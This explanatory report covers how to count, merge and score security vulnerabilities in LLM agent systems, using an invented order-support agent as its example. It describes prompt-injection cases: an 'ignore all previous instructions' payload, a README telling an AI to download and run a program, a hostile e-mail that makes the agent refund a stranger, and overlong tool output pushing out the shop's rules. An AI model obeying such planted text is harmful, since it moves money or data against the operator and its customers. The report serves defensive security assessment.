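# Metrics for reporting security vulnerabilities in LLM agent systems

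## Agent systems, their components and how they are tested

A large language model (LLM) agent system is software in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. When a customer asks for a refund, a chatbot without tools can only write a reply, while an agent system can look up the order and issue the refund. Anyone who can control the model's actions can therefore control refunds, so operators commission security assessments of these systems.

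An assessment usually reports the number of vulnerabilities, the components that contain them, the success rate of attacks, and a severity score for each flaw. Security teams have recorded such figures for ordinary software for decades. These figures are harder to apply to agent systems, because much of an agent's behaviour depends on plain-language text as well as code, and because the same input can lead to a different action on a second run.

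### What an agent system consists of

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM agent as a system whose central decision-maker is a language model that plans, calls tools, acts on an outside environment and adjusts to the results. It describes the agent's operation as a loop of eight stages. The agent takes in the request (perception), fetches relevant information (retrieval), draws intermediate conclusions (reasoning), splits the goal into steps (planning), picks a tool (action selection), runs it (execution), reads the result (observation) and checks its own output (reflection). Simple agents skip planning and reflection, while others repeat action selection, execution and observation many times for a single request.

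An assessor needs an inventory of parts more than a list of stages, because people can inspect, patch or switch off parts. A component is a separately identifiable part of an agent system. The model is at the centre, along with its system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator writes. The orchestrator is an ordinary program that assembles the model's input, receives the action the model selects and passes it on. Tools are functions that carry out actions, such as querying a database or making a payment. Memory keeps information between steps or between conversations. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how attackers can get into such systems, treats the model as an untrusted code generator, so the surrounding software has to check its output before acting on it.

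Many agents also connect to external servers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting agents to outside services. Under both the MCP specification (2025) and the protocol's *Overview* (2026), a server can offer resources (data to read), prompts (message templates) and tools (functions for the model to execute). The specification warns that tools amount to arbitrary code execution, and that developers should distrust even a tool's description unless the server is trustworthy. The model may read that description when deciding which tool to call. The specification adds that the protocol cannot enforce these precautions, which leaves the checking to whoever builds the agent.

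Installed skills are the remaining type. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that someone adds to an agent to teach it a procedure. Skills look like documentation, so an inventory can easily omit them. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a list of such flaws in a public database, includes a similar flaw involving prompt templates. Before version 1.71.0, Eclipse Theia, a platform for building code editors, automatically loaded prompt templates from any folder the user had open, and those templates could override the agent's system prompt. An attacker only had to put such a file in a code repository and get someone to open the repository.

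### An invented example

Suppose a web shop runs an order-support agent with eight components. It is an invented example, with no skills installed.

| Component | What it does | Who maintains it | Outside text it can bring in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat front end | Passes messages between customer and agent | The shop | Customers' messages |
| Orchestrator | Assembles the prompt, passes on tool calls | An open-source project | None of its own |
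| Model with its prompt | Chooses the next action | A model provider; the shop writes the prompt | None of its own |
| E-mail reader | Fetches mail from the support inbox | The shop | Mail from anyone |
| Order-database tool | Looks up orders and addresses | The shop | Delivery notes that customers typed |
| Refund tool | Pays money back | The shop | None |
| Long-term memory | Keeps notes on customers between conversations | An open-source project | Whatever the agent saved from earlier messages |
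| Delivery-tracking server | Returns parcel status over MCP | A delivery company | Status texts and tool descriptions |

No employee approves the agent's refunds before they go out, so the agent is at Level 3 on the four-level scale of Shahriar and colleagues. The scale runs from recommendations only (Level 0) to action from start to finish with little or no human involvement (Level 3). It measures the authority an operator has given the system, so a more cautious shop could run the same model at Level 1.

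### Prompt injection

Five of the eight components can bring in text that someone outside the shop wrote, and all of it may become part of the model's input. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the agent treats as an instruction.

MITRE maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of software and hardware weakness. Its entry for prompt injection, *CWE-1427*, includes a small example program that takes two catalogue numbers from a user, inserts them into the sentence "Explain the difference between {} and {}", and sends the result to a chatbot. An attacker types a valid number into the second field, followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem about a parrot, and the chatbot writes the poem. MITRE suggests rejecting any input that does not have the form of a catalogue number. The shop cannot do this because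 customers' e-mails have no fixed form.

The pirate poem is a direct injection because the attacker types it to the system. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in content that the agent will fetch later. In one of Dehghantanha's scenarios, a coding assistant copies a project from the web, and the project's README file contains an instruction for any AI that reads it to download and run a program. The user did not ask for this and may never see the instruction. In the invented example, the chat window is open to direct injection, and the inbox and the tracking server are open to indirect injection.

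The attack success rate (ASR) is the usual measure of how well such attacks work. It is the number of successful attempts divided by the total number of attempts, under a stated rule for what counts as an attempt and as a success. Shahriar and colleagues, who surveyed 274 papers, report a lack of universally comparable measures beyond ASR.

### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, finding, issue

People use these words loosely, and a count is of little use unless readers know which of them it covers. In one case from the invented example, a stranger emails the support address with a polite question about a parcel, followed by a line telling the assistant to refund a certain order to the stranger's card. The e-mail reader fetches the text, the orchestrator pastes it into the prompt beside the shop's instructions, the model calls the refund tool, and the tool pays the refund to the stranger's card.

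The attack is what a person does, in this case sending the e-mail. The weakness is the type of mistake that let the attack work, here a prompt in which the shop's instructions and a stranger's text look alike. *Weakness*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, gives CWE's definition of the term as a condition in a component that could, in some circumstances, contribute to vulnerabilities. In other circumstances, such as in an agent with no tools and no secrets, the same prompt might harm nobody.

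A vulnerability is the mistake as it exists in a particular system, where somebody can exploit it. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public scheme that gives each disclosed vulnerability in a product its own identifier. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as "an instance of one or more weaknesses in a Product that can ...", causing harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. The rules advise against counting behaviour that has no security impact, so the pirate poem on its own would probably not qualify, though the stranger's refund plainly would.

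OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, makes the same distinction in its glossary entry *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* between a type of flaw, which has a CWE number, and a single flaw in one product, which has a CVE number. For example, a flaw in the code-hosting product GitLab let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue (a ticket closed to outsiders). The GCVE record identifies that flaw as CVE-2024-3303 and classifies it under CWE-1427.

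A finding is one raw report, from a scanner or a tester, that something failed. Suppose a tester reports the refund, and a code scanner separately reports the line that pastes e-mail into the prompt. These two findings have the same cause, so they are merged into one issue, meaning one distinct vulnerability. The refund tool also pays without checking that the order belongs to the person asking, which is a different weakness (CWE-862, missing authorization) and needs a different repair.

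Severity is how much damage an issue would allow. Assessors usually express it as a score or a label such as High. Risk also depends on how likely anyone is to try to exploit the issue and what the operator could lose. A test copy of the agent with no connection to a bank would have the same flaw and the same basic severity, but almost no risk.

MITRE's *CWE VIEW*, a selection of AI-related entries from April 2026, notes that attacks and weaknesses are still difficult to distinguish in this field. "Prompt injection" can refer to either. MITRE lists it as another name for the weakness CWE-1427 but calls it an attack-oriented term, and cautions that an indirect injection may have a different root cause, such as trust in an untrustworthy source. A report of "twelve prompt injections" could therefore mean twelve hostile texts that worked or twelve weaknesses to fix.

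The selection also shows that much of agent security concerns ordinary software flaws. It contains 17 of the 944 weaknesses then in the catalogue (956 since version 5.0, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026)). Four of the 17 are specific to AI. The other 13 are long-known software flaws such as path traversal, where an attacker uses a crafted file name to reach a folder that should be off limits. MITRE observes that many publicly reported AI vulnerabilities stem from common software weaknesses like these. Dehghantanha likewise describes both model failures and traditional software and supply-chain flaws, and cites a study that found 19 ways to run code remotely across 11 frameworks.

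### Three ways of looking for flaws

Findings come from reading the system, from attacking it, or from looking its parts up in a list.

Reading means examining code, prompts and configuration files without running the agent. In the invented example, a scan or manual review could find the missing check in the refund tool, a password left in the system prompt, or a database account with the right to delete orders. Reading can point to a file and often a line, which identifies the component, and a rule-based scanner gives the same result each time if nothing has changed. It cannot establish whether the model will follow instructions in a given e-mail, because the shop's code does not determine that. The shop also cannot scan the delivery company's server, because it does not have the code. Some alarms will be false because a check elsewhere already blocks the attack. For prompt injection, MITRE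 recommends tests on the running product and rates design review as effective, but best when combined with those tests.

Red teaming means attacking the running system. Testers send hostile e-mails and chat messages and see whether money moves. The result depends heavily on what the testers could reach. Shahriar and colleagues distinguish black-box access (send input, watch output), grey-box access (some inside knowledge, such as the system prompt) and white-box access (the model's internal parameters). With agents, it also matters whether the attacker can write to memory, control a tool or publish a page that the agent will read. Shahriar and colleagues call each channel through which an attacker can reach an agent an entry point, and all of these channels together its attack surface. A team that tests only the chat window does not test the shop's inbox, an entry point open to anyone with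 an e-mail account. The survey found many ready-made test sets for user queries and tool responses, but few for messages between agents.

Red teaming is the only one of the methods that shows what the agent does, but its results need careful interpretation. A hostile e-mail that fails once may work on the next attempt, so MITRE advises running the same test several times and repeating it whenever the model changes. A successful attack does not identify the cause. If the agent sends a refund it should not have sent, an outside tester cannot tell whether the orchestrator, the refund tool or both need repair. Under the CVE Program's rules, getting past a detection technique widely known to be imperfect, such as a filter for injections, is not normally a vulnerability in itself. A tester who gets a sentence past the filter has a finding, but whether it is a vulnerability depends on what the sentence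 can then make the agent do.

The remaining method is to list every component with its version and compare the list with public records of known flaws. This takes little effort and requires no attack. For example, GCVE has an entry from August 2026 for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a library of ready-made agent tools. In versions before 0.8.0, a prompt injection could bypass the step in which a user consents to shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. An operator with an older version can look up the library and find both the flaw and the version that fixes it. A match does not prove that the flaw matters for a particular agent, since the agent may never use the shell tool.

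The absence of a match proves much less. The CVE Program advises against assigning identifiers to products that were never publicly available, and the shop wrote four of its eight components for its own use. Their code will most likely never appear in the list, however insecure it is, though open-source libraries inside it may. General-purpose malicious code is not a vulnerability under the rules, so a skill written purely to steal data would get no identifier, though a legitimate product that an attacker has tampered with may get one. The delivery company's server is hard to check because the shop probably does not know which software versions run on it. The rules forbid deciding on the type of technology alone, so AI products are not excluded for being AI. Yet the GCVE listing for CWE-1427 had only 19 vulnerabilities when the Strands entry was the newest, which seems very few given the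 number of agents in use.

Totals from these different methods are therefore not comparable, and a clean result from a lookup gives almost no information about the risk from the stranger's e-mail. Whatever mixture of methods they choose, assessors have to report how many distinct issues the system has, where they are, how often an attack succeeds, and how much damage a successful attack does.

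## What counts as one issue, and how far it spreads

Suppose an assessment of the invented shop's agent produces 20 findings, 12 of them about prompt injection. Eleven come from testers, who made the agent misbehave with nine different hostile texts. The twelfth comes from a code scanner, which flagged the line where the orchestrator pastes e-mail into the prompt. The shop could truthfully report these 12 findings as ten issues, three or one, depending on which findings it counts as the same issue.

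### Four rules for merging findings

| Merge findings that share | Issues left from the 12 findings |
|---|---|
| The attack text | 10: nine hostile texts, plus the scanner's finding, which has no attack text |
| The entry path | 3: inbox, memory, tracking server |
| The root cause | 1: the orchestrator puts outside text beside the shop's instructions with nothing to separate them |
| The repair | 1 if the shop repairs the orchestrator, 3 if it puts a filter on each path |

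Merging by attack text is the easiest method to automate, since a program only has to compare strings. It is also the least useful, because each rewording of a hostile e-mail counts as a new issue, so the total depends on how long the testers worked.

Merging findings by entry path gives a total that depends on the system, and each path usually has an owner who can act on it. But it splits a flaw that is reachable through several paths into several issues, even when a single change would fix it. It can also merge unrelated flaws. For example, an e-mail with a hostile instruction and an e-mail with a hostile database command arrive by the same path but need different fixes.

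Engineers usually want the root cause, but two analysts with full access to the system may still disagree about it. MITRE's *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology* lists prompt injection (CWE-1427) and failure to validate a model's output (CWE-1426). The stranger's refund fits both, because the orchestrator let the e-mail in and nothing checked the model's request to pay.

Under the remaining rule, two findings are the same issue if one repair removes both. The shop can test this by making the repair and running the attacks again. But the shop chooses the repair, and a broader repair merges more findings into one issue. The same choice comes up in ordinary software. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a trial scheme for AI companies that find flaws in bulk, expects them to help when a supplier asks about alternative fixes, such as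 a guard against a much broader class of invalid input. One such guard could replace several narrow patches.

### How the CVE Program counts

A draft from the CVE Program (2016) proposed counting vulnerabilities by whether they can be fixed independently, instead of by type. Under the current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, organizations that assign CVE identifiers should still give different identifiers to independently fixable vulnerabilities. NIST explains this criterion as whether someone can fix one bug independently of other bugs, which is close to merging by repair.

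Under the CVE Program's rules, an assigner who cannot tell whether two issues are independently fixable should assign one identifier. If several products contain the same vulnerable code, they share one identifier. If they have the same flaw without sharing code, or if the assigner cannot tell whether they share code, each product should get its own identifier.

These defaults don't clearly fit an agent system. The shop wrote its e-mail reader and a delivery company wrote the tracking server, but the shop's customers deal with one agent. An assessor who is unsure whether the injection findings are separate issues would count them as one if the whole agent is treated as one product, and as several if each component is. For a report on one agent system, treating the agent as one product seems better, since the purpose is to tell one operator what to repair.

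Prompt injection raises a further problem because the criterion depends on a repair that may not exist. The CVE Program tells assigners to number vulnerabilities whether or not a fix is available, so the assessor has to judge whether one flaw would remain if the other were repaired. Partial defences make this hard to judge. If a change to the orchestrator stops most attacks by e-mail but few through memory, the assessor cannot be sure that the two are separable, and the default is to count them as one issue.

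Assigners also interpret the criterion differently. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which assigns CVE identifiers for software written in the Erlang family of languages, takes "independently fixable" to mean that a change in the affected product itself can fix the issue, without depending on external factors. Under that reading, a flaw that only a new version of the model would fix is not independently fixable by the shop. The CVE Program leaves the interpretation of the term and the number of vulnerabilities to the assigner's judgment, and it lets assigners merge or split identifiers later. A total can therefore change while the software stays the same, so an assessor should record the reason for each merge.

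### One injection that works through several tools

Suppose one hostile e-mail makes the agent refund an order, look up another customer's address and save a false note in memory. The attack has reached three tools and done three kinds of harm, so a tester might well file three findings.

We can count the issues by considering each repair separately. If the shop stops the model from obeying e-mails, all three harms from this e-mail disappear, but a customer could still ask in the chat window for a refund on somebody else's order, because the refund tool still lacks its ownership check. If the shop only adds the ownership check, the refund and the address lookup fail, but the agent still saves the false note. Neither repair makes the other unnecessary, so there are two issues, an injection and a missing check. The number of tools involved describes the extent of the damage and doesn't affect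 this count.

*Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), reports a case where this distinction changes the count. Li and colleagues ran 200 skills that a scanner had flagged, each with a live agent that was fed hostile content. The attacker's command ran in 97 cases (48.5%), but in almost all of them the agent's own command shell had executed the attacker's text before the skill started. The text reached a flaw inside the skill in only 5.0%. Most of the 97 cases therefore had one cause, the way the agent's software passed text through a shell, and do not represent separate vulnerable skills. Patching the skills one by one would not have removed that cause, and Li and colleagues recommend changing the agent's software.

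### A weakness that every agent on one model shares

If a thousand agents use a model that reliably obeys instructions written in some odd format, the flaw could count as one vulnerability or a thousand.

When products are vulnerable because they use another product's functionality, the CVE Program's rules give each vulnerable implementation its own identifier if there is a secure way to use that functionality. If there isn't, a single identifier covers them all. When in doubt, each implementation should get its own.

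So the count depends on whether anyone can use the model securely. If a shop requires an employee to approve every refund, the odd format does little harm. On that view, each shop that skipped the approval is at fault and has its own vulnerability. But an approval step removes much of the reason for having an agent. If a model is secure only when it cannot act on its own, it is fair to call the model itself vulnerable and count one vulnerability.

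Model suppliers mostly place the fault in the application. NVIDIA argues that when an adversarial prompt gets past a model's controls, the model is applying its parameters as trained, and the failure is that the application did not detect or limit the query. It also argues that if malicious code runs while a program loads a model, any CVE belongs to the framework, because switching to a safe file format or another framework removes the risk. OpenAI (2025), in its policy on CVE identifiers, excludes jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules) and policy bypasses, and says that it will generally not reserve identifiers for flaws on its own servers. Both companies have an interest in this view, but others share it. The minutes of the CVE Board (2025), which oversees the scheme, record its AI working group as saying that most issues arise in applications of models. There is less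 agreement on particular cases. The group's survey of its members on which AI cases deserve an identifier had "surprisingly mixed" results, according to minutes from the CVE Program (2025).

The shop's decision is simpler because its report covers one system. It should count the weakness as one issue, however many other agents share it. It should also record the model's name and version, because the provider may fix or worsen the weakness in an update and the shop may not find a public identifier for it. A company that runs five agents on the model should keep one entry that names all five. Otherwise, each agent it launches would add one to its total, even though it has learned of no new flaw.

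### Two flaws that do harm only together

Suppose the tracking server in a variant of the shop's agent accepts status texts of any length, and the orchestrator drops the oldest text, which is the shop's instructions, whenever the model's input gets too long. On its own, a long status text only looks bad, and dropping the oldest text is harmless as long as every component keeps its text short. Together, the two behaviors let an attacker write a status text long enough to push the shop's rules out of the prompt, after which the agent pays refunds that the rules forbid.

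Read literally, independent fixability gives two issues, because the shop could limit the status text or protect its instructions, either one without the other. The CVE Program's other rules point to one issue. Neither flaw qualifies by itself because neither has a security impact alone, and conditions that cause a vulnerability only in combination should count as one. The example in the rules is a buffer overflow (a program writing past the end of its allotted memory) that happens only after an integer overflow (a number growing too big for its storage).

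Counting one issue is better here, but closing that issue can leave a flaw in place. If the shop limits the status text, the orchestrator still drops instructions when its input is long. Someone may later connect a tool that returns long documents, and the attack will work again. The assessor should keep the remaining flaw on file without counting it, and note what would make it dangerous. Public records do not capture such links well. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys called for CVE data to better represent attack paths and the relationships between vulnerabilities.

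A link in a chain counts as a separate issue if it does harm by itself. The missing ownership check lets customers take other people's refunds without any injection, so it is a separate issue even when an attacker combines it with an injection.

### How one scanner merges its findings

Few teams can work through every finding this way, so software does much of the merging. *AGENT AUDIT* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a program that examines an agent's code and settings without running the agent. Its four scanners cover Python code, passwords and keys, MCP settings, and excessive privileges. A rule engine takes their results, maps 73 pattern types to 57 rules, gives each finding a confidence score, and removes duplicates across scanners.

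The one merge that Zhang and colleagues describe in detail is by location. Agent Audit has a general rule for prompt injection and another for agents built with LangChain, a popular framework. When both fire on the same line, the program keeps one finding. This removes obvious duplicates but doesn't merge findings by cause. Two lines that paste outside text into a prompt would remain two findings, even if one change could repair both. The program also follows data only within a single function, so it cannot detect that two flagged tools call the same faulty code.

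The confidence scores also affect the count. A finding starts at 0.90 if it is inside a function that the agent can call as a tool, and at 0.55 if it is in other code. If the program detects a safety check on the data, it multiplies the score by 0.20.

| Tier | Confidence score |
|---|---|
| Block | 0.92 or more |
| Warn | 0.60 to just under 0.92 |
| Info | 0.30 to just under 0.60 |
| Suppressed | Under 0.30 |

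A suspicious line in a tool starts as a warning. If the program recognizes a safety check, the line's score falls to 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.18, and the program suppresses the warning. Two teams that run the same scan will report different totals if one counts only the top tier and the other counts everything down to "Info". Readers can also easily mistake the tiers for severity levels, although the score measures how likely the finding is to be real.

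Zhang and colleagues tested Agent Audit on 22 samples in which experts had marked 42 vulnerabilities. It found 40 and raised 6 false alarms. Its recall (the share of real vulnerabilities it found) was 40/42, or 95.24%, and its precision (the share of its findings that were real) was 40/46, or 86.96%. Two general-purpose code scanners, Semgrep and Bandit, found 10 and 11 vulnerabilities respectively, with no false alarms. Bandit's published recall of 29.7% doesn't fit the benchmark, because its hits and misses add up to 37 instead of 42. Over all 42, its recall would be 26.2%, still far below Agent Audit's.

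These are good results, though Zhang and colleagues built both the program and the benchmark, and an independent test would carry more weight. The benchmark also scores a hit when the file and line match, so it measures whether the program finds flaws in the right place but not whether its total equals the number of distinct issues.

A scanner's total can be much further off than this. Li and colleagues checked 3,428 flagged cases by hand. Of the install instructions flagged for downloading a script and running it immediately, 95.0% were real problems, compared with 5.1% of the cases flagged because a skill seemed to print a password or key. Human reviewers can also disagree. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, two reviewers scored 0.96 for flaws in outside libraries and 0.62 for flaws in the skills' own code. The study counted 315 skills with a confirmed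 exploitable flaw in their own code. It did not merge near-identical copies, so a flaw that people had copied between skills would count once for each skill.

Language models cannot yet reliably group findings by cause. At the CVE Program's July forum, Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University presented research in which models were better at recognizing vulnerable code than at choosing its exact CWE entry. They often chose the wrong entry within the right family.

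### The same flaws under two lists

Counting categories from a published list to avoid the merging problem changes the resulting counts, as *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) shows. The study covers 295 GitHub Security Advisories, which are public notices of flaws in open-source packages, from January 2025 to January 2026. All of them mentioned components related to language models.

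Shifat and colleagues found no new class of weakness specific to language models. Code injection (CWE-94) came up 24 times. Command injection (CWE-77) and unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), in which a program rebuilds data from an untrusted file and may run code hidden in it, came up 22 times each. However, they took the CWE numbers from the advisories, so a flaw filed as command injection stayed in that category even if the attacker got in through a prompt. The absence of a new class may therefore partly reflect how people file advisories.

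Two of the researchers then labelled a random sample of 100 advisories with risks from the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list from the software-security foundation OWASP. An advisory could have more than one label.

| OWASP category | Advisories out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 44 |
| Excessive agency (too much freedom or permission to act) | 20 |
| Prompt injection | 18 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 17 |
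| Unbounded consumption | 17 |
| Improper output handling | 12 |
| Data and model poisoning | 7 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1 |

The column adds up to 136 because 37 advisories carried several labels. Seven of them combined prompt injection, improper output handling and excessive agency. In one of these seven, the attacker's text shaped the input to a tool, weak output handling let that input through, and the system passed it on to be run. A report that counted OWASP labels would count this flaw three times.

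Categories can also hide differences between flaws. The supply-chain label appeared alongside OS command injection nine times, missing authentication six times and SQL injection four times, and these need quite different repairs. The label's total of 44 advisories partly reflects the sample, which consists entirely of flaws in packages that other people build into their software. Shifat and colleagues recommend using both lists, CWE for the mistake in the code and OWASP for the way an attacker reaches it. This works well for describing issues that have already been merged, but neither list provides a rule for merging them.

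### The issue-by-component table

In the invented example, the assessors merge findings that share a repair, and when in doubt they count them as one issue. This reduces their 20 findings to five issues. Each cross marks an occurrence, which means the assessors showed that the issue was present at that component.

| Issue | E-mail reader | Refund tool | Order-database tool | Long-term memory | Tracking server | Findings | Spread |
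|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted text obeyed as instructions | × | | | × | × | 12 | 3 |
| Missing ownership check | | × | × | | | 3 | 2 |
| SQL injection | | | × | | | 2 | 1 |
| Memory shared between customers | | | | × | | 2 | 1 |
| Exposed token | | | | | × | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | | | 20 | 8 |

The injection findings are one issue because a change to the orchestrator could address all three paths. The assessors mark the component through which the hostile text entered. The missing ownership check is one issue because, in this example, both tools fetch orders through the same code, which never checks whether the person asking owns the order. In SQL injection, a customer's text reaches the database as a command. The shared memory lets one customer's notes appear in another's conversation. The token is in effect a password for programs.

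The chat front end, the orchestrator and the model have no crosses, so the table leaves them out. A blank means only that the assessors showed no occurrence there. They may have tested the component and found nothing, or never tested it. Reading down a column gives measures for a component, and these need separate treatment.

### Findings per issue

Findings per issue is the number of findings divided by the number of issues, here 20/5 = 4. It shows how much duplication the merging removed. A high value for a single issue can also mean the flaw is easy to find. Testers and a scanner found the injection issue 12 times, so an attacker would probably find it quickly too.

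The average doesn't show how uneven the figures are. Without the injection issue, the other four have eight findings in total, an average of two. The measure also rises with testing effort. If the testers had used a program to reword their e-mails a thousand times, findings per issue would have risen sharply even though the agent hadn't changed. Nor does a low value mean the risk is low. The exposed token has one finding, perhaps because only one person thought to look, and one exposed password can be enough for a serious theft.

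A value close to 1 may mean either that the assessment produced few duplicates or that nobody merged them. Readers can tell which only if the report gives the merging rule and the number of findings before and after merging.

### Spread

Spread is the number of components at which one issue occurs. The mean spread is the number of occurrences divided by the number of issues, here 8/5 = 1.6. The individual values are more useful to the shop's engineers than the mean. The injection issue has a spread of 3, so after a repair they must repeat the attack through the inbox, the memory and the tracking server, because a repair that works for one may fail for another.

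The mean depends heavily on the merging rule:

| How the assessors merge | Issues | Occurrences | Mean spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the table | 5 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Ownership check split by tool | 6 | 8 | 1.33 |
| Injection split by entry path | 7 | 8 | 1.14 |
| Both split | 8 | 8 | 1 |

All four rows describe the same agent with the same flaws. A team that switched from the first rule to the last between two assessments would report 60% more issues and a lower spread, and a reader might conclude that the agent had more flaws but each was better contained. The number of occurrences is 8 in every row, so it is safer to compare, provided that the inventory has not changed. If someone lists the e-mail reader as two components, one that fetches messages and one that extracts their text, the injection issue may gain an occurrence with no change to the software.

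Spread is also a poor guide to the amount of repair work. The injection issue occurs at three components, but it is probably best repaired in the orchestrator, which has no cross. The flaw with the overlong status text involved two components, and repairing either would have stopped the attack. But if two tools each had their own copy of the faulty ownership check, the shop would have to repair both. A report that gives the spread of an issue should therefore also name the component where the repair belongs.

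## How often an attack succeeds

The issue-by-component table shows that a hostile e-mail can make the shop's agent pay a stranger, but not how often this happens. To measure this, the testers write 40 hostile e-mails, each telling the agent to refund an order to a stranger's card, and send each one five times. The refund tool pays the stranger in 12 of the 200 runs, and all 12 come from four of the e-mails.

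The attack success rate (ASR) is 12/200, or 6%. Four of the 40 texts (10%) worked at least once. An attacker who gets ten independent tries at 6% each has about a 46% chance of at least one refund. Researchers call all of these quantities "attack success rate", so a percentage means little unless readers know how the testers obtained it.

### What an ASR depends on

*HarmBench* (2024), a framework for testing language models, has a formal definition. For a target model f, an unwanted behaviour y and N test inputs x₁ to x_N:

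ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here c is the judge, which gives 1 if the model's output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. HarmBench assumes the model always picks its most likely next word, so one run per input is enough. The shop's agent is less predictable, so the testers divide the successes by all 200 runs.

The formula leaves five choices open.

| Choice | In the invented example | A change that would alter the rate |
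|---|---|---|
| Attacker's knowledge | Can send e-mail, has not seen the system prompt | Let the testers read the prompt and imitate its wording |
| Set of attacks | 40 e-mails asking for a refund | Keep only the four that worked: 12/20, or 60% |
| Number of tries | Five per text, each run counted | Count a text once if any run works: 10% |
| Success rule | The refund tool pays the stranger | Count a run if the agent merely agrees to pay |
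| Judge | A program that reads the payment log | A language model that reads the agent's replies |

The measured success rate can depend more on the set of attacks than on the agent. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in January 2025, describes tests of an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests used AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich in which an agent does office work and meets hostile instructions in its data. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded against the same agent 81% of the time.

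### Refusals, unclear results and unsafe actions

Suppose the shop's 200 runs ended like this:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Agent paid the stranger | 12 |
| Agent openly refused the instruction | 130 |
| Agent neither refused nor paid | 54 |
| Payment log incomplete, outcome unclear | 4 |

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) recommends tracking refusals and ambiguous responses as well as successful exploits. As fractions of all runs, these are:

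Refusal rate = refusals / runs = 130/200 = 65%

Ambiguity rate = unclear results / runs = 4/200 = 2%

The refusal rate and the attack success rate (ASR) needn't add up to 100%. In *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024), indirect injection succeeded 14.2% of the time against agents on each of two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, but the smaller model refused 15.0% of the time and the larger one 3.9%. For prompt injection, a low refusal rate isn't necessarily bad. If a customer's e-mail asks about a parcel and also contains a hostile line, the shop would be happy for the agent to answer the question and ignore the line.

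If all four unclear runs were successes, the ASR would be 8% instead of 6%, an increase of a third. Testers can reduce the number of unclear runs by repeating the judgment. *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, retried every unclear case three times and kept the "unclear" label only if it persisted. At most 1.14% of cases stayed unclear. Counting them all as successes or all as failures changed the overall rates by about one percentage point, which is a small error for a rate of 50% but a large one for a rate of 1%.

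Dehghantanha defines a broader measure, the Unsafe Action Rate (UAR):

UAR = scenarios in which the agent violates a policy / all scenarios

This counts any violation, including one the attacker did not want. Suppose that in eight of the 54 runs with no refusal and no payment, the agent looked up another customer's address. If each run is one scenario, the UAR is 20/200, or 10%, while the ASR is still 6%. Dehghantanha also includes harmless scenarios. If the shop added 200 ordinary e-mails that caused no violations, its UAR would fall to 5% without any change to the agent.

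Dehghantanha's Policy Adherence Rate divides compliant actions by all actions, which can make the same results look much better. If the agent took 800 actions over the original 200 runs and 20 of those actions broke a rule, the rate would be 97.5%. That figure is accurate, but a reader might not guess from it that one hostile e-mail in ten led to a violation.

The Agent Risk Assessment (ARIA) scale from *SafeArena* (2025) sorts outcomes into levels instead. SafeArena's researchers gave web agents harmful tasks and assigned each result one of four levels:

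| Level | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| ARIA-1 | Refuses at once |
| ARIA-2 | Starts the task, then refuses |
| ARIA-3 | Tries to complete the task but fails |
| ARIA-4 | Completes the task |

The share of results at ARIA-4 is an ASR with a strict success rule. The other levels are also useful, because an agent at ARIA-3 may have failed only for lack of skill, and a more capable model might succeed. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark for multi-agent systems, applies the scale to injected instructions, which it fits less well. An agent that answers the parcel question and never acts on the injected instruction has neither refused nor tried to follow it, so it has no obvious level.

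An ARIA-2 rating can also hide real harm. Shahriar and colleagues describe experiments in which agents completed tool calls and refused only at the last step. If the agent issues the refund before it refuses, the shop has still lost the money. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) object in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting* that ASR, refusal rate and ARIA do not show which component let an attack through.

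### How the judge changes the rate

The simplest way to judge whether an attack succeeded is to search the agent's response for words that suggest a refusal. An appendix to *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reproduces a list under which any response containing "I cannot", "never", "is not" or "OpenAI", among other phrases, counts as a refusal. If an agent paid an attacker and added "this payment is not reversible", the response would count as a refusal and the attack would be recorded as a failure.

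A word list can also overcount successes. For one of its test sets, *RedCodeAgent* (2025) counts every response without a rejection phrase as a successful attack. Under that rule, the shop's 54 runs with no refusal and no payment would be counted along with the 12 real successes, and the ASR would be at least 33%.

Agents leave better evidence than chatbots because their actions appear in logs. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that PyRIT, Microsoft's red-teaming toolkit, can score an agent's statement that it will disable a firewall but cannot detect whether it did. Dehghantanha recommends fixed checks on tool requests, file changes and network traffic wherever possible, and says the system under test should never grade itself. TAMAS uses tool logs to determine whether prompt injection succeeded, and a language model as judge where the effect is too subtle to identify from a log.

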